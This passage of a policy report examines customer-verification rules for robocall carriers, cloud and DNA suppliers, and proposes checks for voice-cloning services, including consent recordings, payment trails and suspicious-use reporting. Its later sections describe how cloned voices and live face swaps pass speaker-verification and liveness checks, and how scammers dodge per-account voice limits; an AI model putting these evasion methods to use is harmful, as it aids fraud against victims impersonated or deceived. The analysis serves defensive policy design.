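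The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a fact sheet released with the draft, shows that the commission formally proposed only the per-call penalty and sought comment on the data, verification and retention requirements. The commission also left each carrier to define "high-volume". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* that this could expose carriers to second-guessing later. Drug distributors who set their own limits had the opposite problem, since they could set them too high to have any effect.

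Replies were due by 27 July, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Announces Comment Dates for Know-Your-Customer Further Notice* (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December. Meanwhile, in November, the FCC required internet-calling companies to obtain new certifications before getting phone numbers directly, as Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports. It also cut eight providers off from American networks for ignoring requests to trace illegal calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Cutting off a provider also cuts off all its customers, including any honest ones.

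### Privacy groups, carriers and consumer lawyers

Two American privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), asked the FCC to narrow the plan sharply or drop it. Their *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) raises three main objections.

Groups that oppose the proposed rule requiring phone carriers to verify their customers argue that some people need a phone nobody can trace to them, such as a woman hiding from a violent partner. They also argue that carriers have a poor record of protecting data. A 2021 breach at T-Mobile exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people, and the rule would also cover thousands of small carriers with fewer resources. The groups also say the rule would shut out people who lack documents. More than 7 million voting-age citizens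 have no current government photo identification, and somebody buying a first phone has no alternative number to give.

CDT and EPIC's argument that the checks would do little to stop illegal robocalls is at least as important. Many of these calls start overseas, so collecting documents from hundreds of millions of American subscribers would not stop them. In the FCC's largest robocall case, the operators used shell companies and stolen identities to place more than five billion calls in three months, and CDT and EPIC think their credentials would probably have passed the proposed checks. The two groups would prefer that carriers finish adopting STIR/SHAKEN call signing, which fewer than half have fully done, though the Biden calls show that a signature is unreliable if the check behind it is poor.

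Carriers raised a similar doubt. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members include smaller carriers, told the FCC that fraudsters already pass identity checks with legitimately obtained credentials and then send illegal traffic. Its members want credit for monitoring traffic, which some call "know your traffic". They accept a baseline of a verified name and address plus a contact, and would accept an email address as the contact. They oppose annual re-verification and want a safe harbour. They also fear that the FCC could charge $2,500 for every call a carrier handled while its checks were inadequate, including lawful calls. The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet-calling companies, also asked for a flexible safe harbour.

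Supporters of the plan also wanted it narrower. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which Consumer Reports and three other groups joined, backed identity checks for internet calling, monthly mobile contracts and bulk sales of prepaid SIM cards, but opposed them for a single prepaid phone bought in a shop. The groups argued that a scammer could pay someone else to buy the phone, while a homeless person might lose the only phone service available. Bulk sales pose a different risk. In 2025 the Secret Service seized about 100,000 SIM cards from a network near New York that could place calls in huge numbers.

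The consumer lawyers' strongest argument is for verifying internet calling customers. These customers already have broadband, so they can still call anonymously through a free app like Signal. Verification would therefore place little burden on vulnerable people, and it would cover the service that robocallers use most. The lawyers would also require high-volume customers to provide sample scripts, proof that recipients agreed to be called, and an estimate of their normal traffic. They oppose a safe harbour because it would reward carriers for following a checklist while scammers changed tactics.

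Privacy groups, carriers and consumer lawyers disagree about penalties and safe harbours, but all would concentrate the heaviest checks on high-volume callers. That suits robocalls, which need volume, much better than distress scams, where a caller using a clone of a grandchild's voice may need to make only a few calls a day.

The Consumer Federation of America, which complained that Speechify opens accounts with only an email address, also signed a joint letter to the FCC organised by CDT and EPIC (2026). The two positions are compatible because losing phone access can cut someone off from emergency services, while losing a voice-cloning account usually can't, except for people who are losing their speech.

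### Did the earlier rules reduce robocalls?

YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 46 billion robocalls in 2020, the last full year before STIR/SHAKEN became mandatory, and about 53 billion in 2024. But robocall complaints to the FTC fell by about two-thirds, from 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024.

Neither trend isolates the effect of the rules. YouMail extrapolates from its own users and counts lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that scam calls made up only 22% of the robocalls YouMail tracked in March 2026. The year 2020 is also a bad baseline because the pandemic closed many call centres. Complaints can fall because people get fewer illegal calls, because their phones silence more of them, or because they stop reporting them. Some scammers have moved to text messages, which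 the FTC ranked as fraudsters' most common contact method in 2025. The duty to know customers and STIR/SHAKEN also arrived within months of each other, so national totals can't separate their effects.

The clearest effect followed action against one large operation. In 2022 the FCC ordered carriers to stop carrying traffic from the group behind the five billion calls, which mostly offered fake car warranties, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. The figure is the agency's own and covers only one kind of call, and the callers may have switched to another pitch. But the drop resembles the collapse in methamphetamine supply after the DEA closed two diverting companies, and it had little to do with identity checks on ordinary subscribers.

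By November 2026 Americans were still receiving billions of illegal robocalls a month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. The FCC lacks a good measure of which carriers are doing their job. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency was considering a scorecard for them in September 2026.

### The cloud rule that never took effect

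In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, identify their foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers briefly and moved on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report when foreign customers trained powerful AI models on the providers' servers.

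The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and the internet addresses used for access, verify the customer's identity, and make their foreign resellers do the same. This would have closed the reseller gap that still exists in voice cloning. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but Americans would have faced some checking too, because providers would first have had to establish which customers were foreign.

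Cloud providers could have earned an exemption from the identity requirements by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. Like the safe harbour that phone carriers want, this exemption could have covered programmes that looked good on paper but caught little abuse.

Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's 2021 order on identifying customers remained in force, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule, so researchers have no before-and-after record to study.

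*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, argued that training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that only a few customers buy it, from a small number of providers. Providers could therefore check these customers thoroughly without bothering most cloud users. The checks would also help enforce export controls, since a company barred from buying advanced chips might otherwise rent them.

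Customers could respond as buyers of cold medicine did, by splitting the work among several providers or buying through shell companies. They could also rent from a provider abroad. Large training runs are harder to split than a purchase of tablets because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But better training methods keep lowering the amount of computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss models it was meant to cover.

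Voice cloning needs far less computing power than any such threshold. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for a training run, whereas an open cloning model such as ZONOS3-Mini runs on a laptop. The proposed rule's identity checks had no minimum purchase, so they would have applied to a foreign fraudster who rented a server to run such a model, but not to one who ran it at home.

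## Which conditions made these controls work, and does cloning meet them?

The largest success among the older controls came in 1995, when American authorities cut off two companies that were supplying an ingredient to methamphetamine producers. Few companies sold the ingredient in bulk, and producers had to keep buying it, could make more of the drug with each extra kilogram, and had no quick replacement. Controls did less where one of these conditions was missing, as when thousands of pharmacies sold cold tablets to anyone buying less than the quota.

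The opioid trade met most of the same conditions, yet its controls failed for years. Anyone who added up Kermit's orders could have seen the problem, but distributors could not see each other's sales and the DEA seldom acted on the reports it received. That suggests three more conditions: misuse is visible in the order, sellers share data, and the regulator acts on reports. The table compares the older regimes and cloning on all seven conditions. Four older regimes are too few to show which condition matters most, so a total score would not be meaningful.

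| Condition | Precursors | Opioids | Banking | Phone carriers | Cloning services | Model hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Bulk yes, retail no | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Buyers must keep buying | Drugs yes, explosives no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Harm grows with quantity | Drugs yes, explosives less so | Yes | Mostly | Robocalls yes, targeted calls no | Partly | No |
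| Misuse visible in the order | Bulk sometimes, retail rarely | Yes, in pharmacy totals | Sometimes, in patterns | Sometimes, in call patterns | Partly | No |
| Sellers share data | Retail, in some states | Little before 2018 | A little | When tracing illegal calls | None known | None known |
| Regulator acts on reports | Sometimes | Seldom before 2018 | On a small share | Against some carriers | No US duty to report | No US duty to report |
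| No easy substitute | For some months | No | Partly | No | No | No |

A legislature could create two of these conditions for cloning by requiring services to share data and by funding an agency to follow up on their reports. The other five depend on the product and its market, which a law can change much less.

Cloning services only partly meet the condition that there be few suppliers. The same handful of sellers appears in most of the tests and in Senator Hassan's letters, so a regulator could start with a short list. But anyone with a rented server could build a new cloning service on an open model such as Qwen3-TTS, whereas ephedrine is hard to make. Strict rules for the known companies would probably lead more small ones to enter the market. Model hosting is more concentrated, but another site can post a copy of any file that a big host removes.

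### A pill runs out and a recording does not

Patients use up their pills and illegal laboratories use up their ephedrine, so both have to buy again. Each new purchase gives the seller another chance to refuse, and the total bought indicates roughly how much harm could follow.

A cloned recording can be reused any number of times. The fake Biden message took about 20 minutes to make and was used for 9,581 calls without anyone having to return to ElevenLabs. The phone companies could see the call volume, but ElevenLabs could not.

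Limits on quantity therefore miss some of the worst cases. A ten-hour audiobook contains 1,200 times as much speech as a scammer's thirty-second plea for bail money, so a cap low enough to stop the scammer would also stop the narrator. Faking a recording of a principal making racist remarks also takes only one short clip.

Explosives are a closer match than cold medicine, because a bomber may need only one small order, and counting purchases would reveal little.

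Downloading a model removes the need for even repeat visits. The host sees one download, after which the user can make any number of clones without contacting anyone. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, notes that running a model locally also removes per-use charges. One downloadable model in the review accepts up to ten reference images, so this applies to cloning faces as well as voices. A user might return for a better version, but the old one keeps working.

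### Fraud that does need volume

Some fraud with cloned voices does need a steady supply of new clones. A call centre that imitates relatives needs a different voice for each family, so one that targeted a hypothetical 50 families a day would need 1,500 clones in a 30-day month. Few honest customers would clone that many people. A service could catch this pattern by counting the voices each customer clones instead of minutes of audio, though it would have to make allowances for dubbing studios and documentary makers.

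Scammers also have to keep using the cloning tool during a live conversation. A recorded clip can't answer a grandmother who asks which hospital her grandson is in, so the caller has to generate a reply. On a hosted service, each reply and its script pass through the company's computers. This is why the table gives cloning services a "partly" for repeat buying and for harm that grows with quantity.

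A customer can evade a limit on voices per account by opening many accounts, as smurfs spread purchases of cold medicine over many buyers. At ten voices per account, the imaginary call centre would need 150 accounts. That is easy if the service asks only for an email address. If it asks for verified identification, the centre needs 150 real, borrowed or forged identities. Identity checks probably help most by making a limit on volume hard to evade.

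However, a call centre that poses as a bank's fraud department may not need a clone, because the victim doesn't know what the bank's employee should sound like. A stock voice or a human caller will do. We can't tell from the official loss figures how much of the fraud comes from call centres that need many clones and how much from callers who need only one.

### What an order reveals

Synthetic DNA is a more recent comparison. A laboratory sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Most of this work is ordinary research, but someone could use the same service to build a dangerous virus. The think tank IFP explains in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that a supplier can see from an order both what the customer wants and who the customer is.

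Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids can compare the sequence a customer orders with those of known pathogens. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of official and industry guidance and found that they broadly agree. Under this guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but look into a customer's background and purpose only when an order contains a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent. Most customers therefore only have their identity verified.

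A cloning service sees the voice sample and the script, which is more than a pharmacy clerk or a phone carrier usually sees, but it can't tell from an order alone that the customer means harm. A script in which a grandson begs for bail money could come from a television drama, and there is no list of dangerous voices beyond the public figures some companies block. The service can, however, test whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, by comparing a newly recorded statement with the sample.

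That weakens the closest published argument for bank-style checks on an AI service. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes such checks for AI tools that design proteins. It argues that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company hosting the tool should ask whether it can trust the user. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their researchers. The host would also screen the designs and look for behaviour that didn't match the stated research.

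The reasoning of Feldman and his co-authors applies only partly to cloning. They see little reason for people outside research institutions to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents, but plenty of people outside any institution have a good reason to clone a voice. Institutions could vouch for the staff of a film studio or broadcaster, but not for someone making a family history. A cloning service can also often test consent directly, so it has less need to rely on the customer's identity.

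Asking customers their purpose has worked poorly even in a specialised trade. Carter and her co-authors report that people ordering sequences of concern often write only "research purposes". Detailed answers may not help much, because a reviewer who knows one pathogen may know little about another. Staff at a cloning company would more easily understand a stated purpose such as "family history", but it would be no easier to verify.

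### What sellers and regulators learn from each other

A test by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows why sellers need to share information. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers. The buyer used a false name, had no connection to influenza research and lied about an employer. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of the 38 shipped DNA, enough to make the virus three times over. Each supplier saw only its own order, just as each distributor to Kermit saw only its own pill shipments.

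Feldman and his colleagues suggest that companies hosting biological AI tools share lists of the users they have banned, so that a user who loses one account can't move to a competitor. Cloning services could do the same, but only if they knew who their users were, because a banned user could get around a list of email addresses by using a new one. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer wrongly banned by one service could lose access to all of them.

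The United States is trying to give DNA screening the active regulator that the opioid trade lacked. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring people who take federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the security non-profit NTI, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers by trying to get past their screening, so the system will no longer rely only on companies vouching for themselves.

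王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that experts welcomed the policy but found gaps. Esvelt warned that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Drew Endy of Stanford University pointed out that NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guaranteed funding. The policy is also enforced through research grants, since violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Most customers of voice and likeness cloning services receive no federal grants, so a rule for cloning would need a different penalty.

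Other proposals to extend bank checks to AI assume those checks have worked better than the evidence shows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks on buyers of AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance". The evidence from banking supports a narrower claim, that identification helps investigators trace suspects. Researchers have not found a measurable fall in crime or laundering. Egan and Heim, in a more cautious proposal for cloud providers, advise against a computing threshold low enough to catch every AI model, because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Cloning needs so little computing that any threshold low enough to catch it would have the same problem.

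### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a cloning service has 1,000,000 customers, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) intend to commit fraud. Its check detects 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative because cloning companies have not published real ones.

The check flags 900 fraudsters and 19,980 honest customers. Only about 4% of the 20,880 flags are correct, even though the check is fairly accurate, because honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 999 to one. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, the share of customers who are malicious.

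| Malicious customers | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

Catching more fraudsters barely improves these odds. If the check detected all 1,000 at the 0.1% base rate, just under 5% of flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of correct flags to 31%, as would a tenfold rise in the base rate. A service can also raise the base rate by using the check only on a riskier group, such as accounts that have cloned dozens of people. DNA suppliers do something similar when they ask detailed questions only about sequences of concern.

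Reviewing each flag also costs money. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many commenters on the US government's earlier DNA screening framework said the greatest expense was having experts review false positives. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of checking one customer at $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with help from an AI model. On 41 test profiles, the best model was correct 90.2% of the time and the human reviewers 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

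At those prices, reviewing the 20,880 flagged customers would cost about $293,000 by hand or $25,000 with AI. That comes to $326 or $27 for each fraudster found. Reviewing all one million customers would cost $14 million or $1.2 million, and a single manual review would cost more than two months' payments on a $6 plan. Cloning customers would probably be harder to check than the researchers in the study, who had publications, patents or news coverage to look up. The estimates also leave out the cost of writing to customers for more information.

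The harm to honest customers depends on what follows a flag. If the service closed every flagged account, it would turn away about 22 honest customers for each fraudster. If it asked for a spoken consent statement, most people cloning their own voices could clear themselves in a minute, though people who have lost their speech could not. If it sent every flag to the police, they would get about 22 honest customers' names for each fraudster's and might soon ask it to stop, as McKesson says some DEA offices did about its printouts.

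### How much misuse would move elsewhere?

Even an accurate check doesn't prevent misuse that moves to another tool. A simple estimate of the share of misuse prevented multiplies the share that occurs on services the rule covers, the share of that misuse the checks stop, and the share of stopped offenders who don't go elsewhere. With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the rule would prevent 21% of misuse.

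If 70 of 100 attempted frauds use a covered service and the checks stop 42 of them, but half of those 42 offenders find another tool, the rule prevents 21 frauds. Perfect checks would raise that only to 35. With the original checks, the rule would prevent 42 frauds if nobody switched tools and about 8 if four in five did.

The share of offenders who move is therefore the most important number to learn, and nobody has measured it for cloning. The older regimes offer only rough guides. On one estimate, Mexican imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect of American methamphetamine controls on price. If the same share of cloning offenders moved, the rule would prevent between 7 and 16 frauds in 100, though that estimate concerns prices, not numbers of offenders. After OxyContin was reformulated, heroin deaths replaced the deaths that the new tablet prevented. If cloning followed that pattern, the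 rule would bring no gain.

DNA suppliers face a version of this problem too, because benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA fragments themselves, without a supplier to screen the order, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains. The new American policy requires the machines it covers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that the many machines already in use remain a risk, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Open cloning models resemble those older machines, because people already have copies. However, a cloning model needs only a computer, while a benchtop machine needs fresh chemicals, and British guidance covers sales of some of them.

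Rules in one large market can sometimes reduce displacement to other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread DNA screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. A foreign cloning service that sells subscriptions to Americans might respond similarly, but someone who gives a model away would not have this commercial incentive.

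Offenders also have to find a lax seller. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets two complementary goals for 2030: more than 80% of DNA suppliers should screen orders and customers, and bad actors should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. Cloning is far from meeting these goals. Consumer Reports and other testers have named the services that accept a ticked box, and scammers can read those results. Publishing the results still makes sense while most services are lax, because a scammer could find a lax one by trying two or three, and publicity gives companies a reason to improve.

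The three shares in the estimate also affect one another. A stricter check stops more people but gives more of them a reason to look for another tool, and better open models reduce the share of misuse on covered services. The estimate counts every fraud equally, but offenders who switch tools are probably more determined than those who give up, and they may steal more. Preventing 21% of attempts could therefore prevent less than 21% of the losses.

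## What could a verification duty for cloning services require?

A duty on hosted cloning services wouldn't stop offenders who run an open model at home, so it should place little burden on honest customers and focus on misuse that depends on a service. Lawmakers would have to decide whom the service checks, when, how strictly, and what records it keeps afterwards. Experience with the older regimes supports a consent check for every clone of a real person, a payment card or similar means of tracing every account that makes such a clone, and identity documents only for customers who clone many people.

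### Whom to check, and when

The account holder is the easiest person to check, but may be a reseller whose own customers make the clones. A cloning rule could make resellers verify those customers, as the unfinished American cloud rule would have done for foreign resellers. The rule would need to require more than a reseller's promise, because Lingo accepted a one-page form from its customer and never checked it before the fake Biden calls. The cloning service could require a separate code for each of the reseller's customers, so that it could count the voices each one cloned without learning their names. It could also audit the reseller's records.

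Consent checks are easier to run through a reseller. With Speechify's API, the reseller shows the speaker a phrase and records them reading it, but Speechify checks the recording. According to its API release note, Speechify has closed a gap that let an account holder read the phrase in their own voice and then clone someone else's.

| Point in time | What the service can learn | Check that fits | Main weakness |
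|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Email address, card or phone number | Card or phone number | Stolen cards, rented numbers |
| First clone of a real person | The sample, and whether the speaker takes part | Consent check | A cloned consent recording |
| Cloning many people | How many voices, and how quickly | Identity document and purpose | Straw customers |
| Live generation | The words, as the customer sends them | Monitoring | Little time to react |

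Checking documents at a customer's first clone, rather than at sign-up, would avoid burdening the many people who never clone anyone, such as those who use Speechify to read articles aloud.

Some companies already limit how many cloned voices a customer can have, and a law could use such a limit to trigger verification. OpenAI allows each organisation 20 voices made from recordings. xAI's *Custom Voices* allows 30 per team, and advises customers who reach the limit to delete a voice or ask for more. A scammer could therefore clone a voice, use it, delete it and start again. A legal threshold should count the voices a customer makes in a month, not the number in storage.

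Scammers use live generation to answer a victim's questions, but a person who has lost their speech may use it all day to talk to their family. That person needs one voice, so live use should lead to a document check only when the customer also clones many people.

Stronger checks also have limits. A phone number does little to identify a customer where people can buy SIM cards anonymously and in bulk. A document check is harder to evade, but Wu and colleagues cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people using conversational AI tools to edit images of identity documents. A service that relies on a photograph of a document would need to compare the photograph with independent records and with the customer's live face.

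### A consent check, step by step

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes the consent check at PatientDesk AI, which sells Turkish speech software. The company uses the check for "professional" clones, which it trains on one to five minutes of speech.

The service first shows the speaker a sentence chosen at random from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. The speaker reads it aloud in the browser, and speech recognition software transcribes the reading and checks the words.

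The service then compares voices using *speaker verification*. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that this method reduces a known person's recording and the new recording to "voiceprints", sets of numbers that represent each voice. Software scores how similar the voiceprints are. PatientDesk accepts a score of 0.45 or more. In a live test, a different speaker scored 0.20, and the service refused the reading within three seconds.

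Raising the threshold lets fewer impostors through (false accepts) but turns away more genuine speakers (false rejects). At a threshold of 0.45, Saygili and colleagues report false rejects of 0.5% and false accepts of 0.45%. At those rates, if 10,000 people tried to clone their own voices, about 50 would have to read again or give up. If 10,000 customers tried to clone someone else's voice by reading the sentence themselves, about 45 would succeed.

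These rates come from recordings of only 13 people. The researchers had 84 pairs of recordings by the same speaker, so a single failure would have given a rate of 1.2%. The 0.5% must therefore be an estimate rather than a simple count of failures.

OpenAI instead has the speaker read a fixed statement of ownership and consent, available in 16 languages, and lets the customer use the same recording to make several voices of that speaker. This is convenient for an actor who needs a few attempts, but anyone else who obtains the recording also has the required words in the speaker's voice. A recording of a random sentence soon becomes useless. Microsoft has the speaker state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which at least ties the consent to a particular customer.

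A successful check shows only that the speaker agreed at that moment. Martin's aunt might sincerely record her consent for a family history and still know nothing about his calls to her bank. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) therefore argues that speakers should be able to keep track of their consent, update it and withdraw it. The video company HeyGen lets people whose voices it has cloned request removal at any time, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026). A law could make this right useful by requiring the service to give the speaker, not just the customer, a receipt and a link for withdrawing consent.

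### When the consent recording is a clone

The PatientDesk error rates apply only to impostors who speak in a human voice different from the target's. A customer who already has a clone of the target's voice can make it read the phrase. Speaker matching offers little protection against this because developers build cloning systems to reproduce the features it measures.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems. They tested the clones on a speaker matcher that they had set to accept only 0.01% of impostors. It accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three systems. The researchers trained the cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech per person, so a scammer with half a minute of speech from social media might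 have less success.

A service can add a detector that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues tested one that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems it was trained on, meaning the rate at the setting where it misses clones as often as it wrongly flags real people. On speech from eight other systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. At that setting, the service would miss about a quarter of clones and wrongly flag about a quarter of honest speakers. The second test had only 326 clips, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

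Other research finds that the result depends on the cloning tool. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports error rates of 1.0% to 2.4% for six systems that clone from a short sample, but 8.6% and 22.3% for two others. A scammer needs only one tool that the detector handles badly. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, found that general-purpose AI models that process audio performed close to guessing until the researchers trained them for the task.

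Combining the two checks helps, but some clones would still get through. If the speaker matcher accepted between 43% and 83% of clones, and a detector independently accepted 25% of those, then 11% to 21% would pass both. A customer allowed five independent attempts would have a 43% to 69% chance of passing at least once. Attempts with the same tool would probably succeed or fail together, so the true chance could be lower, but a service should still limit retries.

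Face checks have the same problem. Services often ask a person on camera to turn their head or wave a hand, because a recording can't respond. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) points out that an attacker can fake the response live with a face swap built from one public photograph and software that feeds the result into the call as if it came from a camera. The study tested random gestures in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some faked. One signal, based on the delay before the response, scored 0.73 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

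Several measures could make it harder to pass a consent check with a cloned voice. PatientDesk refuses to synthesise any sentence it is currently asking a speaker to read, so nobody can use its instant clones to pass the check for a professional one. A competitor's clone would still work. If all services began their consent statements with the same words, each could refuse to generate those words. No company can recognise a competitor's random sentence, so the best phrase would probably combine a standard statement with a few random words, although open models would still generate it.

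A service could also contact the speaker by another route, such as a phone number that the customer doesn't control. This would be harder to fake than audio, but the service would need independent reason to believe that the number belonged to the speaker, because Martin could give the number of his own second phone.

The consent check is still worth requiring. It would stop Martin, who has a birthday video but no clone, as long as he couldn't easily get a clone elsewhere, which is a strong argument for applying the check to every hosted service at once and to every kind of clone. For instant clones, PatientDesk currently relies on the customer's own statement, as ElevenLabs does, though it plans to add live verification.

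### Consumer Reports' recommendations and the card trail

In March 2025 Consumer Reports recommended a wider set of safeguards, which Brookman presented to the Senate. It said companies should confirm consent with a unique script, collect a payment card, name and email address, watermark their audio, and offer a tool that detects it. They should also block clones of influential people and refuse to generate phrases common in scams. It asked them to consider making clones under staff supervision instead of selling do-it-yourself tools. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the recommendations also included data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than necessary).

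The card, the watermark and the recognition tool work best together. Suppose police have a recording of a fake distress call. If the watermark survives, they can use it to identify the company that made the audio. The company's logs then lead to an account, and the card leads to a bank that knows its customer. Without the watermark or some other way to identify the company, police would not know whom to ask for the card details. Phone calls degrade audio, so a company would need to test whether its watermark survives them.

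Requiring a payment card would be little trouble for honest customers, because people already use one to buy most online services. But a stolen card leads investigators to another victim, and a prepaid gift card bought with cash may lead only to a shop. Services can often recognise prepaid cards from their first digits and refuse them, though this would exclude some people without bank accounts. They can also ask the card's bank to confirm the payment with the holder. European rules usually require this for online payments but exempt many under €30, and most cloning plans cost less than that.

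Brookman argues that existing American law could already support a duty to verify. The FTC successfully sued Qchex, which let customers create cheques drawn on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards against fraud. In Brookman's view, the high risk meant that Qchex had to make sure customers controlled the accounts and to act on complaints. A cloning service can similarly ask for evidence that a customer controls a voice. This argument relies on the rule against unfair practices, so it avoids part of the problem that the Rytr order created for claims about dangerous tools. It would still require evidence that missing checks were likely to cause substantial injury.

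The unfairness standard also limits what a regulator can demand. Brookman says companies need not spend unlimited sums pursuing offenders, but must take cost-effective measures that would have prevented a greater harm. An automatic script check seems to meet this test more easily than staff review of every clone.

### Reporting suspicious use

A suspicious-use report would resemble a bank's suspicious activity report. One signal is too little evidence for a report, since only about 4% of flags were correct in the earlier example. A combination of signals would be better grounds, such as several failed consent checks followed by a scam script, or dozens of new voices on an account whose card belongs to a banned customer. An attempt to synthesise a consent phrase is especially strong evidence, because honest customers rarely have a reason to do it.

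Reports also need a recipient with staff to read them. The DEA's field offices received opioid reports that never reached its central database. A better model is the American law that requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to one body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Lawmakers could give the FBI's internet crime centre a similar role for cloning, since it already collects victims' complaints and could compare them with the services' reports.

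Companies would want legal protection before reporting their customers. American law protects banks from lawsuits over their suspicious activity reports, but cloning services have no such protection. Federal privacy law also restricts what communications providers may voluntarily give the government, and lawmakers should say whether those limits apply to the scripts customers submit to cloning services. If the legal protection covered only reports made in good faith, customers reported out of malice could still sue. A strict penalty for every missed report would encourage the kind of defensive filing that fills FinCEN's database.

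Services could also share a list of banned customers. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs such a database for banks and other companies. To place a fraud marker against someone, a member must have enough evidence to report the case to the police. The marker normally stays for six years. People can challenge it, but many learn of it only when a bank closes their account. A cloning list would need to apply the same standard of evidence, notify the customer and remove entries sooner. It would also need to identify customers by something harder to replace than an email address, such as a coded version of a card or document number.

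### Identity checks that AI developers already run

Some AI developers verify customers without being legally required to. Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, which its contractor Persona checks. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards but not student cards or employee badges, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. It hasn't said how many users will face the check. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* suggests that signals linked to particular capabilities trigger it, which resembles how DNA suppliers look more closely at sequences of concern.

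OpenAI verifies organisations that want access to its most advanced models. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that, under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The waiting period limits how many organisations a straw customer can verify. Suppose a cloning service adopted the same rule and let each verified organisation make 20 voices a month. A call centre that needed 1,500 voices a month would need 75 organisations. If it replaced them every month, it would need 225 different people's IDs over three months.

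Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access. According to OpenAI's *API organization verification*, some products and programmes also require a separate review or limit access to a list of approved users, and approval for one doesn't carry over to another. Such trusted-access programmes decide whether someone should have a sensitive tool separately from verifying who they are.

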